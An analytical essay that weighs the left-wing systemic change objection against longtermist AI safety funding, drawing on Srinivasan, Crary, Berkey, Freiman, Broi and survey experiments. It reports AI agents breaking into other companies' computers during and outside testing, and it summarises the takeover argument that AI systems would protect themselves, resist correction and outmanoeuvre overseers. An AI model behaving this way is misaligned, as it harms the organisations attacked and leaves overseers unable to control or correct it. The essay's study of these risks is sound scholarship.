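# The Systemic Change Objection to Longtermism and AI Safety

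## The objection and what it is aimed at

The systemic change objection is a criticism of effective altruism, a movement and set of ideas about using evidence and reasoning to do the most good with a given amount of money or time. In this debate, systemic change means changing the institutions, laws or ownership that produce a problem, rather than relieving its effects. Critics, most of them on the left, complain that effective altruists relieve the effects and leave the institutions alone. They first made this complaint about work on world poverty, and now also make it about work on artificial intelligence and about longtermism, the view that improving the long-run future is a key moral priority or, in its strong form, the main one.

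### The ideas under attack

Two Oxford philosophers, Toby Ord and William MacAskill, started the effective altruism movement. In 2009 they founded Giving What We Can, a charity that encourages people to give away at least a tenth of their income, and in 2011 MacAskill set up 80,000 Hours, which advises people on careers. Giving What We Can's *What is effective altruism?* includes MacAskill's 2019 definition, which involves working out how to "maximize the good with a given unit of resources" and then acting on the answer.

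That unit matters because effective altruists ask what one more of it would achieve. This is marginal reasoning, which means choosing by the expected effect of one more unit of money or time while taking everyone else's conduct as given. The philosopher Amia Srinivasan, in *Stop the Robot Apocalypse* (2015), explains it with an example from MacAskill's book *Doing Good Better*. The average doctor in a rich country saves many lives, but one more doctor there saves few, because the existing doctors already do most of the life-saving work. One more doctor in a very poor country does about a hundred times as much good. If you took that job, you would save 300 lives over 40 years, but if you turned it down, someone else would probably take it and save most of them. If you instead went into finance and gave $50,000 a year to a charity that saves a life for every $3,400 by handing out bed nets,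 you would save around 580 people whom nobody else was going to save. MacAskill once concluded from this sort of reasoning that the harm a lucrative job does is morally irrelevant, since a replacement would do the same harm. He later retreated from that view, partly because a person who goes into banking probably adds to the number of bankers.

Effective altruists use the same reasoning to choose causes. They look for problems that are large, tractable and neglected because, according to the movement's own introduction, *Effective altruism in depth*, an additional person can have the greatest impact on them.

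Existential risk, the risk of human extinction or of the permanent loss of most of humanity's potential, scores very high on size. Nick Bostrom, the philosopher who popularised the idea, estimated that 10⁵² people might yet live if humanity masters interstellar travel and learns to upload minds to computers. Srinivasan supposes that this estimate has a 1 per cent chance of being right, and that some project lowers the risk by a billionth of a billionth of a percentage point. The expected gain is then 10⁵² × 10⁻² × 10⁻²⁰, or 10³⁰ lives. She puts this at a hundred billion times the value of saving a billion people now, though her figures give a ratio of about 10²¹. On this reasoning, almost any chance of reducing existential risk, however slight, outranks providing bed nets.

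Among existential risks, effective altruists worry most about AI. *Effective altruism in depth* describes a worst case in which people lose control of systems far more capable than themselves and end up with as little say over their future as chimpanzees have over theirs. It also describes a bad outcome in which a tiny elite gains extreme power. AI safety is work meant to prevent severe harm from advanced AI. It includes technical alignment (research on making AI systems pursue the goals their developers or users intend) and AI governance (work on the laws, standards, institutions and agreements that shape how people build and use AI). Some critics use "AI safety" only for worries about a rogue superintelligence, and part of the disagreement comes from that difference in usage.

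Effective altruism covers more than AI safety. Zachary Robinson, head of the Centre for Effective Altruism, says in AFP's *Under fire over AI, effective altruism wants to tell its own story* (2026) that AI safety now gets the most emphasis, but that global health and development has for many years received much more money. The movement also has critics on the right, whose complaint is nearly the opposite of the left's. David Sacks, a venture capitalist and adviser to President Trump, has said publicly that groups tied to effective altruism belong to a "Doomer Industrial Complex" that pushes for tougher AI regulation.

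### From Srinivasan to Crary

The systemic change objection is older than effective altruism. *The Institutional Critique of Effective Altruism* (Berkey 2017) finds an early version in a 2002 article by Paul Gomberg against the philosopher Peter Singer's arguments for giving to famine relief. By the summer of 2015, the economists Angus Deaton and Daron Acemoglu, among others, were raising the objection with Singer in a *Boston Review* discussion of poverty.

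Srinivasan's review of *Doing Good Better*, published in the *London Review of Books* that year, extended the objection to AI. Much of the review repeats the charge about poverty. She writes that MacAskill passes over the sources of global misery, such as debt, war and the exploitation of labour, and that his movement "doesn't try to understand how power works, except to better align itself with it". She says the movement calculates as if everyone else will carry on as usual. She then turns to a conference that effective altruists held that summer at Google's headquarters, where, by a journalist's account, existential risk dominated much of the programme. The remedy they favoured for a robot apocalypse was more money for AI research. She was not surprised that this appealed to Silicon Valley, or that Peter Thiel, Jaan Tallinn and Elon Musk were paying for such work, since it implied that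 the industry's own work was overwhelmingly important to humanity.

Srinivasan also conceded that nothing in effective altruism rules out radical causes, and that it might in theory turn out to support anti-capitalist revolution. Defenders have cited this concession ever since. But she doubted that the method could ever reach such a conclusion. MacAskill had helped an Oxford student decide whether to go into politics by using the historical odds of such a student entering Parliament, one in thirty, to calculate an expected value of £8 million. Srinivasan asked what the corresponding figure would be for a revolutionary, and thought that nobody could supply one. Effective altruists generally took the review well. The person who opened a *thread for discussing critical review of doing good better* on the Effective Altruism Forum ranked it with the most thoughtful outside criticism in some time.

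Alice Crary, a philosopher at the New School for Social Research in New York, argues in *Against 'Effective Altruism'* (2021) that effective altruists lack what they need to assess institutional change. She starts from the familiar charge that the movement suffers from "measurability bias", a preference for single actions whose short-term effects are easy to count. Effective altruists had answered that this was a fault of execution, and that better measures, drawn from history and social theory, would let them assess social movements too. Crary replies that better measures won't help, because recognising an injustice requires knowing the history and workings of the institution that produces it, and seeing it from an engaged standpoint. Effective altruists, she argues, judge from no particular standpoint.

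Two years later, Crary applied the argument to longtermism in *The toxic ideology of longtermism* (2023). She writes that an uncritical attitude to existing political and economic institutions is part of longtermism's "philosophical DNA". She holds that longtermism owes its success to its compatibility with the arrangements that have brought the world close to the catastrophes it aims to prevent. She takes climate change as her example and points out that Ord and MacAskill recommend clean energy, geoengineering and international schemes for cutting emissions, all of which leave the economic order as it is. MacAskill also writes that companies like Shell need to go out of business and that he supports systemic change, but Crary dismisses this as empty rhetoric because he then asks the reader to donate to an effective charity. She writes much less about AI. She suspects that Ord ranks it above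 environmental breakdown only because rogue AI, considered by itself, looks like a problem that his kind of instrument can solve. She also asserts that longtermism "hastens the sorts of hazards it is supposed to head off", but doesn't explain how it would do so in the case of AI.

In the spring of 2026 Crary gave three talks in which the AI companies became central. She spoke in an Oxford Union debate, *This House Believes that Modern Philanthropy is a Tool for Reputation Laundering* (2026), then gave an inaugural lecture that Public Seminar (2026) published, and on 17 April spoke in The Hague under the title *How philosophers are giving ideological cover to big AI* (2026). In the April lecture she argues that longtermists present artificial general intelligence, meaning machines with human-level intelligence in all or most domains, as humanity's most important project. Anyone who accepts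 this will think the harms of building it are small by comparison. The many harms she lists include biased algorithms, exploited workers and data centres that use enormous amounts of energy. Those who fear the technology and those who want to race ahead both benefit from the story, since both treat the project as momentous. None of this requires bad faith, and the organisers' page for the event, ESDiT's *Doing Good in the Age of Big Tech and Declining Democracy* (2026), describes her subject as ways of thinking that can "unintentionally legitimise Big AI".

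Some of Crary's case is thinly supported. She says that people who worry about AI catastrophe often try to block regulation of other harms. In the version that Public Seminar printed, her support for this is a remark by the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton that concerns such as racial justice are not "as existentially serious" as machines taking over. Hinton was ranking two problems, not opposing a law. Crary also doesn't want AI companies to care less about safety. At the Oxford Union, she said that their recent retreat from it "is not progress".

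### The argument in five premises

Neither Srinivasan nor Crary sets the objection out in steps. Put as an argument about AI catastrophe, it runs as follows.

1. Longtermist funders choose work by its marginal effect and take existing institutions as given.
2. Much of the danger from AI comes from those institutions.
3. Work chosen in this way goes mostly to technical fixes and elite research that leave the institutions unchanged.
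4. It also strengthens the companies that drive the danger.
5. Feasible work that confronts corporate and political power would reduce the danger more.

Therefore resources should move to the work that premise 5 describes.

Premise 1 joins two claims, one of which can be true without the other. A funder who takes other people's conduct as given may still spend her own money on changing a law. Berkey bases his defence of effective altruism on this point. He argues that the movement's core commitments would allow its members to put most of their time and money into institutional reform if the evidence favoured it. He adds that people who already support efforts to prevent extinction that are unlikely to succeed ought to be open to reform efforts that are also unlikely to succeed. If he is right, premise 1 is false as a claim about the method and can be true only as a claim about what funders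 habitually do. Refuting that claim as well would require a record of grants and careers that aimed to change institutions and that funders chose for their marginal effect.

The institutions in premise 2 are the companies that train the most capable models, the markets that reward them for speed, and the governments that permit or encourage the race. The premise would be false if AI were about as dangerous when developed by a public laboratory with no rivals or shareholders, because the difficulty of controlling such systems would then account for nearly all of the risk. The word "much" allows for both institutions and the difficulty of control to contribute to the risk, but in that case the premise may not be enough to support the conclusion. Whether the premise is true also depends on which danger is meant. Crary doubts that language models will become agents at all and is mainly concerned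 with harms that people suffer now.

Premise 3 can be checked by counting where money and careers go, though the result depends on how they are classified. The premise would be false if a large share went to law, regulation and public campaigns that bind the AI companies. *Effective altruism in depth* lists several achievements in AI: a best-selling book by Bostrom, a research centre at Berkeley, alignment teams inside DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, and some research agendas. The list includes no statute or treaty, which illustrates what the critics have in mind. But these are a few examples on an introductory page, and they don't show how money and careers are divided overall.

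The fourth premise makes a causal claim, so proof of friendly relations is not enough to establish it. Kessler (2024), in *Longtermism, Big Tech, and the Rebalancing of Historical Time*, calls longtermist ideas an important ideological source for elite figures in the industry. That may well be true, but the industry might have grown just as large, just as fast, without them. A critic has to show that the companies are stronger than they would otherwise have been, whether through better products, better recruits, a better reputation or lighter regulation. Evidence that safety work hurts the companies more than it helps them would count against the premise.

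The argument depends mostly on premise 5, which can fail in several ways. The work might be politically infeasible. It might succeed without reducing the danger, if a broken-up or nationalised company kept building the same systems. Or it might help, but by less than the same money would achieve in alignment research. The word "more" also creates a difficulty for the critics. Srinivasan doubted that anyone could put a number on radical change, and if she is right, nobody can say with confidence that it beats the alternative. Crary rejects talk of doing the "most good" as confused, so she could not assert the premise in these words. Her remedies in the April lecture are to keep private money out of journalism, politics and education, and to protect universities as places for studying society. Neither acts directly on an AI company. Other writers have to supply the measures that would, such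 as antitrust, public ownership and worker power.

It is possible to accept some of the five premises and reject others. Premise 5 yields the conclusion when combined only with the modest principle that resources should go where they reduce the danger most. The first four premises explain how longtermists came to miss it, and the fourth adds that their present work does damage. An effective altruist could therefore accept premise 5, reject premise 1, and disagree with colleagues only about where the next dollar should go. Someone who accepts premises 2 and 3 but not 4 thinks that safety work is harmless but beside the point. Others stop well short of the conclusion. *Engaging with Long term AI Risk Narratives* (2025), from the advocacy group AlgorithmWatch, takes long-term risks seriously but finds gaps in both longtermism and effective altruism as applied to the social and political effects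 of AI. It also objects to the outsized attention that superintelligence receives while existing models already need governing.

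## Is AI catastrophe a distraction or a product of the economic system?

Critics on the left disagree about whether the danger of AI catastrophe is real, but often overlook this disagreement because they share an opponent. Some make the distraction claim, that catastrophe is speculative and talk of it draws attention and money away from people AI already harms. Others make the competition claim, that the danger is real and capitalist competition causes it.

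### Opposite advice to funders

Crary made the distraction claim in her April 2026 lecture, arguing that no amount of projected wellbeing in a digital future can justify neglecting the harms that AI does now. In *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, a position paper for AlgorithmWatch, Loi, Müller and Spielkamp (2025) explain how this neglect might come about. If funders rank causes by expected value, as in Bostrom's calculation, even a small chance of extinction outweighs any harm confined to the present, including violations of living people's rights. They accept that work on present harms and work on long-term risks could in theory inform each other, but they think this way of ranking causes prevents it.

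The competition claim had an early outing in a socialist magazine. Jacobin's *Can Humanity Survive AI?* (2024), a cover story by the journalist Garrison Lovely, opens with technologists who are relaxed about human extinction. Google's co-founder Larry Page has reportedly called efforts to prevent it "speciesist", and the computer scientist Richard Sutton told Lovely that biological extinction is "not the point". Lovely takes the danger seriously, and he objects that some of the richest men in the world may be deciding the matter for everyone else. He later discussed why the companies can't be trusted to regulate themselves in Current Affairs' *What Harms Will AI Cause, and What Can We Do About Them?*

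By the summer of 2026, AI models had broken into other organisations' computers while their developers were testing them, and people on the American left sharpened their argument. They now said that systems which defy their developers' intentions are mostly a product of the race between companies. They also argued that campaigns against data centres or particular uses of AI don't limit what the systems can do, so the left should demand public control over AI capabilities as well. Senator Bernie Sanders wrote to the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta and told them to pause AI development.

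The distraction and competition claims imply opposite advice for a foundation. If the distraction claim is right, the foundation should stop funding work on AI catastrophe and spend the money on problems such as discrimination by hiring software. If the competition claim is right, the danger is real and the foundation should keep working on it by funding campaigns to restrain the companies. Only the competition claim fits the five-premise argument that institutions cause much of the danger and that confronting them would do more to reduce it. Someone who thinks the danger is imaginary can't make either claim about it. The distraction claim is a separate objection, which would apply equally to a socialist who wanted to nationalise OpenAI for fear of extinction.

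Crary's 2023 essay argues both that longtermists divert attention from present misery and that they hasten the hazards they hope to prevent. These complaints are consistent when she applies them to climate change, because she has no doubt that it is dangerous. They are much harder to combine for AI, because she suspects that language models are unlikely ever to become agents, and if she is right, there is no robot takeover for longtermists to hasten.

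Loi and colleagues suggest one way to reconcile the claims. Human rights violations might erode democracy, a weakened democracy might fail to coordinate, and without coordination a society might be unable to deal with an existential threat. Money spent on reducing present harms would then also reduce the risk of catastrophe. They acknowledge that this needs empirical research, and the argument still depends on some existential threat being real.

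### Whether fear of extinction crowds out other worries

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested the distraction claim on the public. They ran three preregistered online experiments with 10,800 people between February and June 2024. The first included 3,000 Americans, the second 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third 4,800 Americans. Some participants read five headlines, with opening lines, about AI as a threat to human existence. Others read about its immediate harms or its benefits, and a control group read nothing. The researchers used ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times, so that the groups would differ only in what they read about.

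Participants then rated AI's capability to cause various outcomes, how likely those outcomes were within ten years, and how large their impact would be, though not every study asked for all three. The extinction headlines slightly raised ratings of AI's capability to cause an existential disaster, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first study and 0.25 in the third. If the distraction claim is right, ratings of immediate harms should have fallen at the same time. The table shows the extinction headlines' effect on those ratings. The p-values account for the number of hypotheses tested, and researchers usually treat an effect as real only if its p-value is below 0.05.

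| Rating of immediate harms | Study | Scale | Effect | Adjusted p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | 1 | 1–5 | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
| Capability | 3 | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| Capability | 3 | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood | 2 | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| Likelihood | 3 | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact | 2 | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| Impact | 3 | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

Only one of the seven estimates is negative, and it narrowly misses the threshold. The larger third study did not reproduce it. Its estimate was +0.11 (unadjusted p = 0.45), which implies a 95 per cent confidence interval of roughly −0.2 to +0.4, so a true fall of 0.42 looks unlikely. Even after reading about extinction, participants thought AI more likely to cause immediate harms than existential ones.

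The blog post *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* treats Hoes's findings as settling the question, saying that the distraction claim "simply is not true". Hoes was more careful, saying in a University of Zurich press release that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of alertness to present problems.

Her caution is justified. Participants can rate every danger nine out of ten, but a legislative committee with time for one AI bill or a foundation with a fixed budget has to choose among them. Either could neglect algorithmic bias even if everyone involved stayed just as worried about it. Comparing readers of extinction headlines with people who read nothing also doesn't show what happens when an editor runs a story about extinction instead of one about bias. The mechanism that Loi and colleagues describe doesn't depend on public opinion,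 since a few large donors who rank causes by expected value would be enough to produce it.

Some campaigners have the opposite worry, that the risk of extinction hardly moves the public. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025), which tested messages on 1,063 people, argues that messages about existential risk have not produced sustained mobilisation, and that concern rises when the subject is jobs, relationships or mental health. If this is right, warnings about extinction hold too little public attention to draw much of it away from other issues. People who argue that they distract from present harms would also have a practical reason to campaign on those harms.

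The evidence on budgets and laws is thinner. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) splits the distraction claim into four parts: talk of existential risk is said to attract hype and investment, let technology executives dominate policy debates while they lobby for self-regulation, help companies steer discussion towards the future, and make legislators concentrate on systems that don't exist yet. The paper finds little support for any of these. Investment in generative AI grew nearly eightfold from its 2022 level to $25.2 billion, but the success of ChatGPT is a simpler explanation than talk of existential risk. Tobacco and energy executives also dominated policy debates, usually by playing risks down. California Governor Gavin Newsom signed bills on deepfakes and vetoed one aimed at catastrophic risk from the largest models. President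 Biden's executive order on AI dealt with bias, fraud and lost jobs.

These examples show that politicians kept dealing with present harms after extinction entered the news, but not how much more they would have done if it hadn't. Swoboda and colleagues concede that there may be some trade-offs since, for instance, removing bias from training data might do nothing to prevent a catastrophe. They also accept that the British government's 2023 AI Safety Summit emphasised existential risk, which they consider normal for an international meeting. Uuk works at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on existential risk. The American examples are from 2023 and 2024. A better test would track the share of AI grants and bills devoted to present harms over several years, and compare funders who took up existential risk with those who did not.

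Even that test couldn't establish whether the diverted money was wasted, because that depends on how likely the catastrophe is. In an editorial quoted in *Big bang, low bar*, *Nature* asked for discussion of "actual risks" instead of existential ones, which assumes that existential risks aren't actual. *Views on AI aren't binary* (Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas, 2024) traces much of the quarrel between AI ethics and AI safety to disagreement about this likelihood. People in AI ethics generally think the chance of losing control of AI is negligible for the foreseeable future, while people in AI safety generally expect that someone will eventually be able to build agents nobody can control. Their views about urgency, budgets and each other's good faith follow largely from these beliefs.

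### Whether language models can be agents

Crary doubts that language models will improve themselves, as people who fear an explosion in machine intelligence expect, because she thinks this would require agency. She defines agency as the ability to step back from an impulse to believe or do something and ask whether one should. Language models, she says, only seem to mean what they say, because they are sensitive to how often expressions occur in their data. She sees no clear reason to expect agency from such systems, and she calls the hope that it will simply emerge more religious than scientific.

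But she doesn't explain why self-improvement needs agency of this kind. A program might write better code for its successor without considering whether it should. Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026), in *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, use the term "agentic tool" for a system that can pursue specified goals with some operational autonomy. Such a tool needn't have human-like intentions or moral responsibility. It could still do a lot of damage, and might be more dangerous because it can't step back and question an impulse.

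In this operational sense, language models had become much more capable by the time Crary spoke. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, estimates the length of the tasks that a model can complete half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need to do them. In 2025 it found that this length had been doubling about every seven months for six years.

Some models also acted outside the limits their developers had set. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face during a test of their hacking skills. Other AI companies then searched their training records and found attacks they hadn't known about, and models built by Anthropic and Meta turned out to have hacked other companies too. Years earlier, safety researchers had shown in the laboratory that a model given an impossible task may find a solution that goes against its user's interests.

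Crary could reply that none of these models reflected on whether to act on an impulse. That may be true, but the lack of reflection did not make the organisations they broke into any safer. The incidents also make it harder to separate present harms from speculative ones, because loss of control over an AI agent has now harmed real organisations. Bristow and colleagues had already said that "long term" was probably an inaccurate label for such problems, since they might do significant harm within a decade.

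Human extinction would take much more. Swoboda and colleagues lay out the usual argument that AI could cause it. Developers can't specify exactly what they want from a system. Whatever its goal, the system will tend to protect itself and acquire resources, because both help it reach that goal. It may then improve itself until it far exceeds human intelligence, resist attempts to correct it, and outmanoeuvre anyone who tries to regain control.

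The 2026 incidents support the part about specification, since the models did things their developers hadn't wanted, but they offer weaker support for the part about resources. OpenAI's agents did gain access to another company's computers, but they were taking a hacking test, so this doesn't show that a system with a quite different goal would do the same. None of the incidents involved a system that had improved itself beyond human intelligence or that people were permanently unable to stop. *Humanity in the Age of AI* (El Louadi, 2025) examines each step from intelligence explosion to lethal misalignment, and a sceptic could accept that the 2026 incidents happened and still doubt the later steps.

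Expert opinion doesn't settle the question either. The survey *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) found that the AI experts least familiar with basic AI safety ideas were also the least concerned about catastrophe. Learning more might make them worry more, but people who already worry may also be more likely to read up on the subject.

AI agents have already broken into real organisations, so even a funder who gives no weight to extinction has a reason to pay for work on controlling them. This weakens the distraction claim as a reason to leave the field. The break-ins alone don't establish the competition claim, which would also require evidence that competition caused them and that engineers working without commercial pressure would have prevented them.

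## Marginal reasoning when the cause is speculative

Premise 1 of the systemic change objection is that longtermist funders choose work by its marginal effect and take existing institutions as given. When critics made the same objection to charity for the poor, effective altruists answered with examples in which somebody needs rescuing now. Longtermists fund work on AI to prevent a catastrophe that hasn't happened, so it isn't obvious that the same answers apply.

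### The lake and the fence

Freiman (2025), in *Is Effective Altruism Anti-political?*, imagines hundreds of children drowning in a lake. The local community has started building a fence to keep children out of the water. A volunteer who works as a lifeguard will save several children. If she helps build the fence instead, she will make no real difference, because there will be either plenty of builders without her or too few even with her. Freiman concludes that she should spend all her volunteering hours as a lifeguard, and that it would be wrong to spend any of them on the fence. He takes no position on how many hours she is obliged to volunteer.

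The lifeguard stands for someone who donates to the Against Malaria Foundation, which hands out bed nets, and the fence builder for someone who campaigns against the causes of poverty. Freiman supposes for the sake of argument that ending capitalism would do more good than increased charitable giving, but he denies that one more person should therefore join the campaign. The philosopher Brian Leiter had complained that this way of calculating guarantees the survival of the existing economic system, since each person's contribution to changing it looks negligible. Freiman replies that we would starve if everyone became a neurosurgeon instead of a farmer, but that nobody thinks this is a reason not to become a neurosurgeon.

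Berkey presents critics with a dilemma. If the evidence favours a reform, effective altruists can back it. If a person's efforts for the reform would be futile, it is unreasonable to ask her to make them while people she could have helped go without. Chappell (2023) argues similarly in *Why Not Effective Altruism?* that critics whose evidence shows systemic change is the better bet can appeal to effective altruist principles in its favour, while critics without such evidence have no grounds for calling it better.

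These replies defeat premise 1 as a claim about principle. But they also imply that, in practice, people should treat the sick and leave the revolution to others. That advice depends on the rescue being nearly certain to succeed and the campaign being hopeless. The introduction to a Knowledge at Wharton interview with Berkey draws the same contrast by comparing a doctor who treats a wounded soldier with one who only protests against the war.

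### When both options are work on the fence

Unlike treating a wounded soldier, alignment research is mainly meant to prevent a harm that may never occur. Suppose a researcher finds a way to detect when a model is deceiving its users. Her work will prevent a catastrophe only if someone later builds a dangerous system, her method works on it, the developer uses the method, and nobody else was about to find it. Similarly, campaigning for a law on dangerous models will prevent a catastrophe only if the law passes, officials enforce it, and companies don't find a way round it. Some research on controlling today's AI agents does have a present benefit, but that is not the main reason longtermists fund it.

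Freiman's argument against the fence builder therefore applies to both the campaigner and the alignment researcher. The alignment field will either solve its problem without the researcher or fail even with her. Longtermists rightly reject this argument, because there is some small chance that her contribution will be decisive, and a small chance of preventing extinction is worth a great deal. The campaigner can give the same reason, so a longtermist who accepts long odds for research can't reject a structural campaign merely because it will probably fail.

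Berkey noticed this parity in 2017 and used it against the critics. He suspected that many of them would think work on existential risk misguided. If so, they need a principled reason to rank their own speculative causes above both bed nets and preventing extinction, and he couldn't see what that reason would be.

Difficulty of measurement also gives no reason to prefer one option over the other. Some critics say that effective altruists can't deal with structural injustice because nobody can quantify it. Chappell answers that any estimate would be rough, but so are estimates of the value of humanity's whole future, which effective altruists make anyway. This is a fair reply to the charge of measurability bias. It also means effective altruists can't dismiss a campaign against the AI companies on the ground that its effects are hard to measure.

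Longtermists might still say that their chances of success, though small, are not tiny like the revolutionary's. The philosopher Petra Kosonen defends this view of longtermists' chances in a working paper, summarized in the post *Summary: Tiny Probabilities and the Value of the Far Future*. She tries to show that longtermism survives even if people may ignore any probability below some threshold. In one calculation, she assumes that AI has a 0.1 per cent chance of causing extinction in the next hundred years, and that $1 billion of safety work would remove a hundredth of that risk. The work would then lower the probability of extinction by 0.001 × 0.01, or 1 in 100,000.

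Whether 1 in 100,000 is tiny depends on the threshold. The naturalist Buffon proposed ignoring anything less likely than 1 in 10,000, which was the chance that a man of 56 would die on a given day. The mathematician Condorcet proposed 1 in 144,768. Kosonen's figure falls between the two thresholds, but she regards it as conservative. If she had used the median expert estimate of 5 per cent for the risk from AI, the billion dollars would have cut that risk by 1 in 2,000, which is above both thresholds.

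Few people have a billion dollars, and by Kosonen's estimate, a donor who gives $10,000 to AI safety lowers the risk by 1 in 10 billion, which is below either threshold. She replies that donors should consider what they can achieve together. If an asteroid were approaching and we had many cheap defences, each very unlikely to work, it would be absurd to launch none of them just because each one would probably make no difference.

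Leiter made a similar argument about anti-capitalists when he wanted effective altruists to ask what they could achieve if they all took up radical politics. Freiman answered that an individual has to consider what other people will actually do. One reader of the Kosonen summary raises the same objection to Kosonen, saying that he can't choose what procedures everyone else follows. Both collective and individual reasoning are defensible, but the same standard has to apply to AI safety and political campaigning. If a safety donor may count the chance that the whole field succeeds, a campaigner may count the chance that her whole movement does. If neither may do so, and tiny probabilities don't count, the small donor has no case for AI safety.

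The reply succeeds against some proposals. The chance that a grant brings about world socialism could easily be a million times smaller than the chance that it improves alignment research. A gap that large is much less plausible for a campaign to make AI companies submit to outside inspection before they release a model.

### What a large funder can do

Freiman's volunteer is one person with a few hours to spare. Berkey likewise argues partly from the observation that no individual can bring about institutional change on her own. Tracy Isaacs, a critic he quotes, made an exception for people with a billion dollars to give. The exception matters here because a few very large donors pay for much of the work on AI catastrophe. Coefficient Giving, a grantmaker close to effective altruism and called Open Philanthropy until late 2025, gave $350 million to the charity evaluator GiveWell in 2022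 alone, according to Chappell.

A funder of that size can buy a good part of the fence. Her decision also changes what other people do, so she can't take their conduct as given to the extent that a volunteer can. If she announces a large programme on AI law, people will found organisations to apply for the money, graduates will train for the jobs, and smaller donors may follow her lead. So she needs to know what the whole programme would achieve, and the effect of its first dollar may be a poor guide to that.

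Even small donors may go wrong by considering only their own gifts. Dietz (2019), in *Effective Altruism and Collective Obligations*, imagines two people choosing between GiveDirectly, which transfers cash to very poor people, and a group that lobbies against immigration restrictions. Each gift to GiveDirectly lifts one person out of poverty. If both donors support the lobbyists, the restrictions will fall and millions will escape poverty, but a single gift to the lobbyists achieves nothing. If each donor expects the other to choose GiveDirectly, each does the most good by choosing it too. Two people then escape poverty instead of millions, although neither donor has made a mistake by the standard of marginal reasoning.

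Dietz concludes that effective altruism is incomplete. He thinks effective altruists have an obligation as a group, in addition to each person's obligation to do the most good, and that they could meet it by asking what part each should play in the group's best plan. Freiman objects that a donor who thinks like this still needs some assurance that the others will play their parts. He suggests a contract under which people pledge, say, $5,000 each to the lobbyists. If the pledges reach $10 million, which in his example is enough to secure the reform, the lobbyists get the money. If the pledges fall short, each donor gets the $5,000 back plus $200. Pledging is then the best choice for each donor individually, so no group obligation is needed.

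Broi's *Effective Altruism and Systemic Change* makes the simpler point that real donors can talk to one another, and that anyone who wants to do the most good has a reason to do so. That seems right for AI, where the few main funders go to the same conferences. If they have neglected structural work, it is probably not because they failed to coordinate.

Broi finds a more likely fault in how effective altruists compare causes. They favour neglected problems because they expect diminishing returns, where each further dollar achieves less than the last. Owen Cotton-Barratt, whom Broi quotes, compared choosing a cause to prospecting for gold, where the first people to arrive pick up the nuggets. But there may also be a huge seam that yields nothing until enough people dig. Institutional change may be like this, because a bill that gets only half the votes it needs doesn't pass.

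Broi illustrates the problem with two agents who can each work on an easy project or a systemic one. They produce 1 unit of good if both choose the easy project, 0.6 if they split up, and 2 if both choose the systemic project. Suppose a funder controls both agents and assigns them one at a time, each to the project where that agent will add most. The first would add 0.6 on the easy project and nothing on the systemic one, so the funder chooses the easy project. The second would then add 0.4 there and nothing on the systemic project, so the funder makes the same choice. Each assignment is correct at the margin, but the funder ends up with 1 unit of good when she could have had 2.

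Broi points out that the problem disappears if nobody knows where the threshold lies. A law might need exactly $50 million of campaigning, but a funder who doesn't know this can only guess how much each additional million raises the chance of success. Her expected returns may well diminish, even though the actual returns come all at once. Broi also admits that he has not shown that these assumptions guide effective altruists in practice.

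Chappell sees this as an ordinary disagreement about facts rather than a bias. He fully expects that large grantmakers would fund systemic change if given compelling evidence that its benefits were disproportionately large. He may be right, but compelling evidence of a threshold is hard to get until somebody has crossed it, and a funder who ranks causes by what the next grant would achieve has little reason to study what a hundred grants would achieve together. Premise 1 is therefore defensible only as the claim that funders may have a bad habit of overlooking the combined effect of many grants.

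Broi adds that easy projects can make systemic ones harder. When a charity provides a service that the state should provide, it may attract the people who would otherwise have pressed the government to do so. Similarly, technical fixes to AI could prevent the minor accidents that would have moved legislators to act. That would be a drawback of alignment research, but hardly a reason to let the accidents happen.

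### Short timelines and the danger of backfiring

Even if research and campaigns are both unlikely to succeed, longtermists can prefer research because they think politics is too slow. Berkey notes that just institutions take a long time to achieve, especially when people who profit from the existing ones resist change. Someone who expects dangerous AI within five years has little reason to support a political movement that would need twenty years to succeed.

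But short timelines also count against slow research, such as a theory of machine goals that might take decades to complete. They don't count against all political work, since a legislature can pass an emergency law in weeks once enough members want one. Freiman allows that a person may have good reason to join a revolution when a tipping point is near and she has strong grounds for thinking it would do good, but he thinks we will rarely be in that position. The break-ins of 2026 may have brought the politics of AI closer to such a point, but nobody knows how close.

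Short timelines also weaken one of Freiman's own doubts about political reform. He thinks reforms on behalf of future generations face a Catch-22. We need them because voters and politicians won't make sacrifices for people who don't yet exist, and for the same reason they are unlikely to adopt them. A catastrophe that might happen within ten years threatens the voters themselves, so they don't need to care about the distant future to want protection from it. Freiman's example of a promising political cause is more money for pandemic prevention, which a government can find in its budget without most citizens noticing. A campaign to restrain AI companies would still be harder than that, because the companies would certainly notice it.

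The danger that radical change will backfire is a better reason for caution. Chappell points out that a flawed structure may be too costly or too risky to replace. *My new article on EA and the systemic change objection*, a post by the philosopher Timothy Syme on the Effective Altruism Forum, presents a socialist version of the objection. One commenter replied that socialist states had tended to stagnate, misallocate goods or cause colossal suffering. A botched attempt to restrain AI could do less dramatic harm, such as driving development to a country with weaker rules or annoying a governing party so much that it repeals existing rules.

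How much this matters depends on what the campaigners want. Berkey observes that milder reforms tend to be easier to achieve, cheaper to carry out and less likely to have unforeseen bad effects. Nationalising every AI company could go wrong in many more ways than requiring them to report accidents. But a mild reform may also do less to reduce the danger, so campaigners can't decide how ambitious to be on the basis of caution alone.

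### A worked comparison

Syme said in the discussion of his article that the value of joining a revolution depends on how much one person can contribute, how likely socialism is to come about and work, and how much better it would be. He thought this calculation could favour revolution more than people expect, partly because those who start a movement probably contribute more than those who join near the end. The same approach works for AI, with a fourth quantity for the harm a failed campaign might do.

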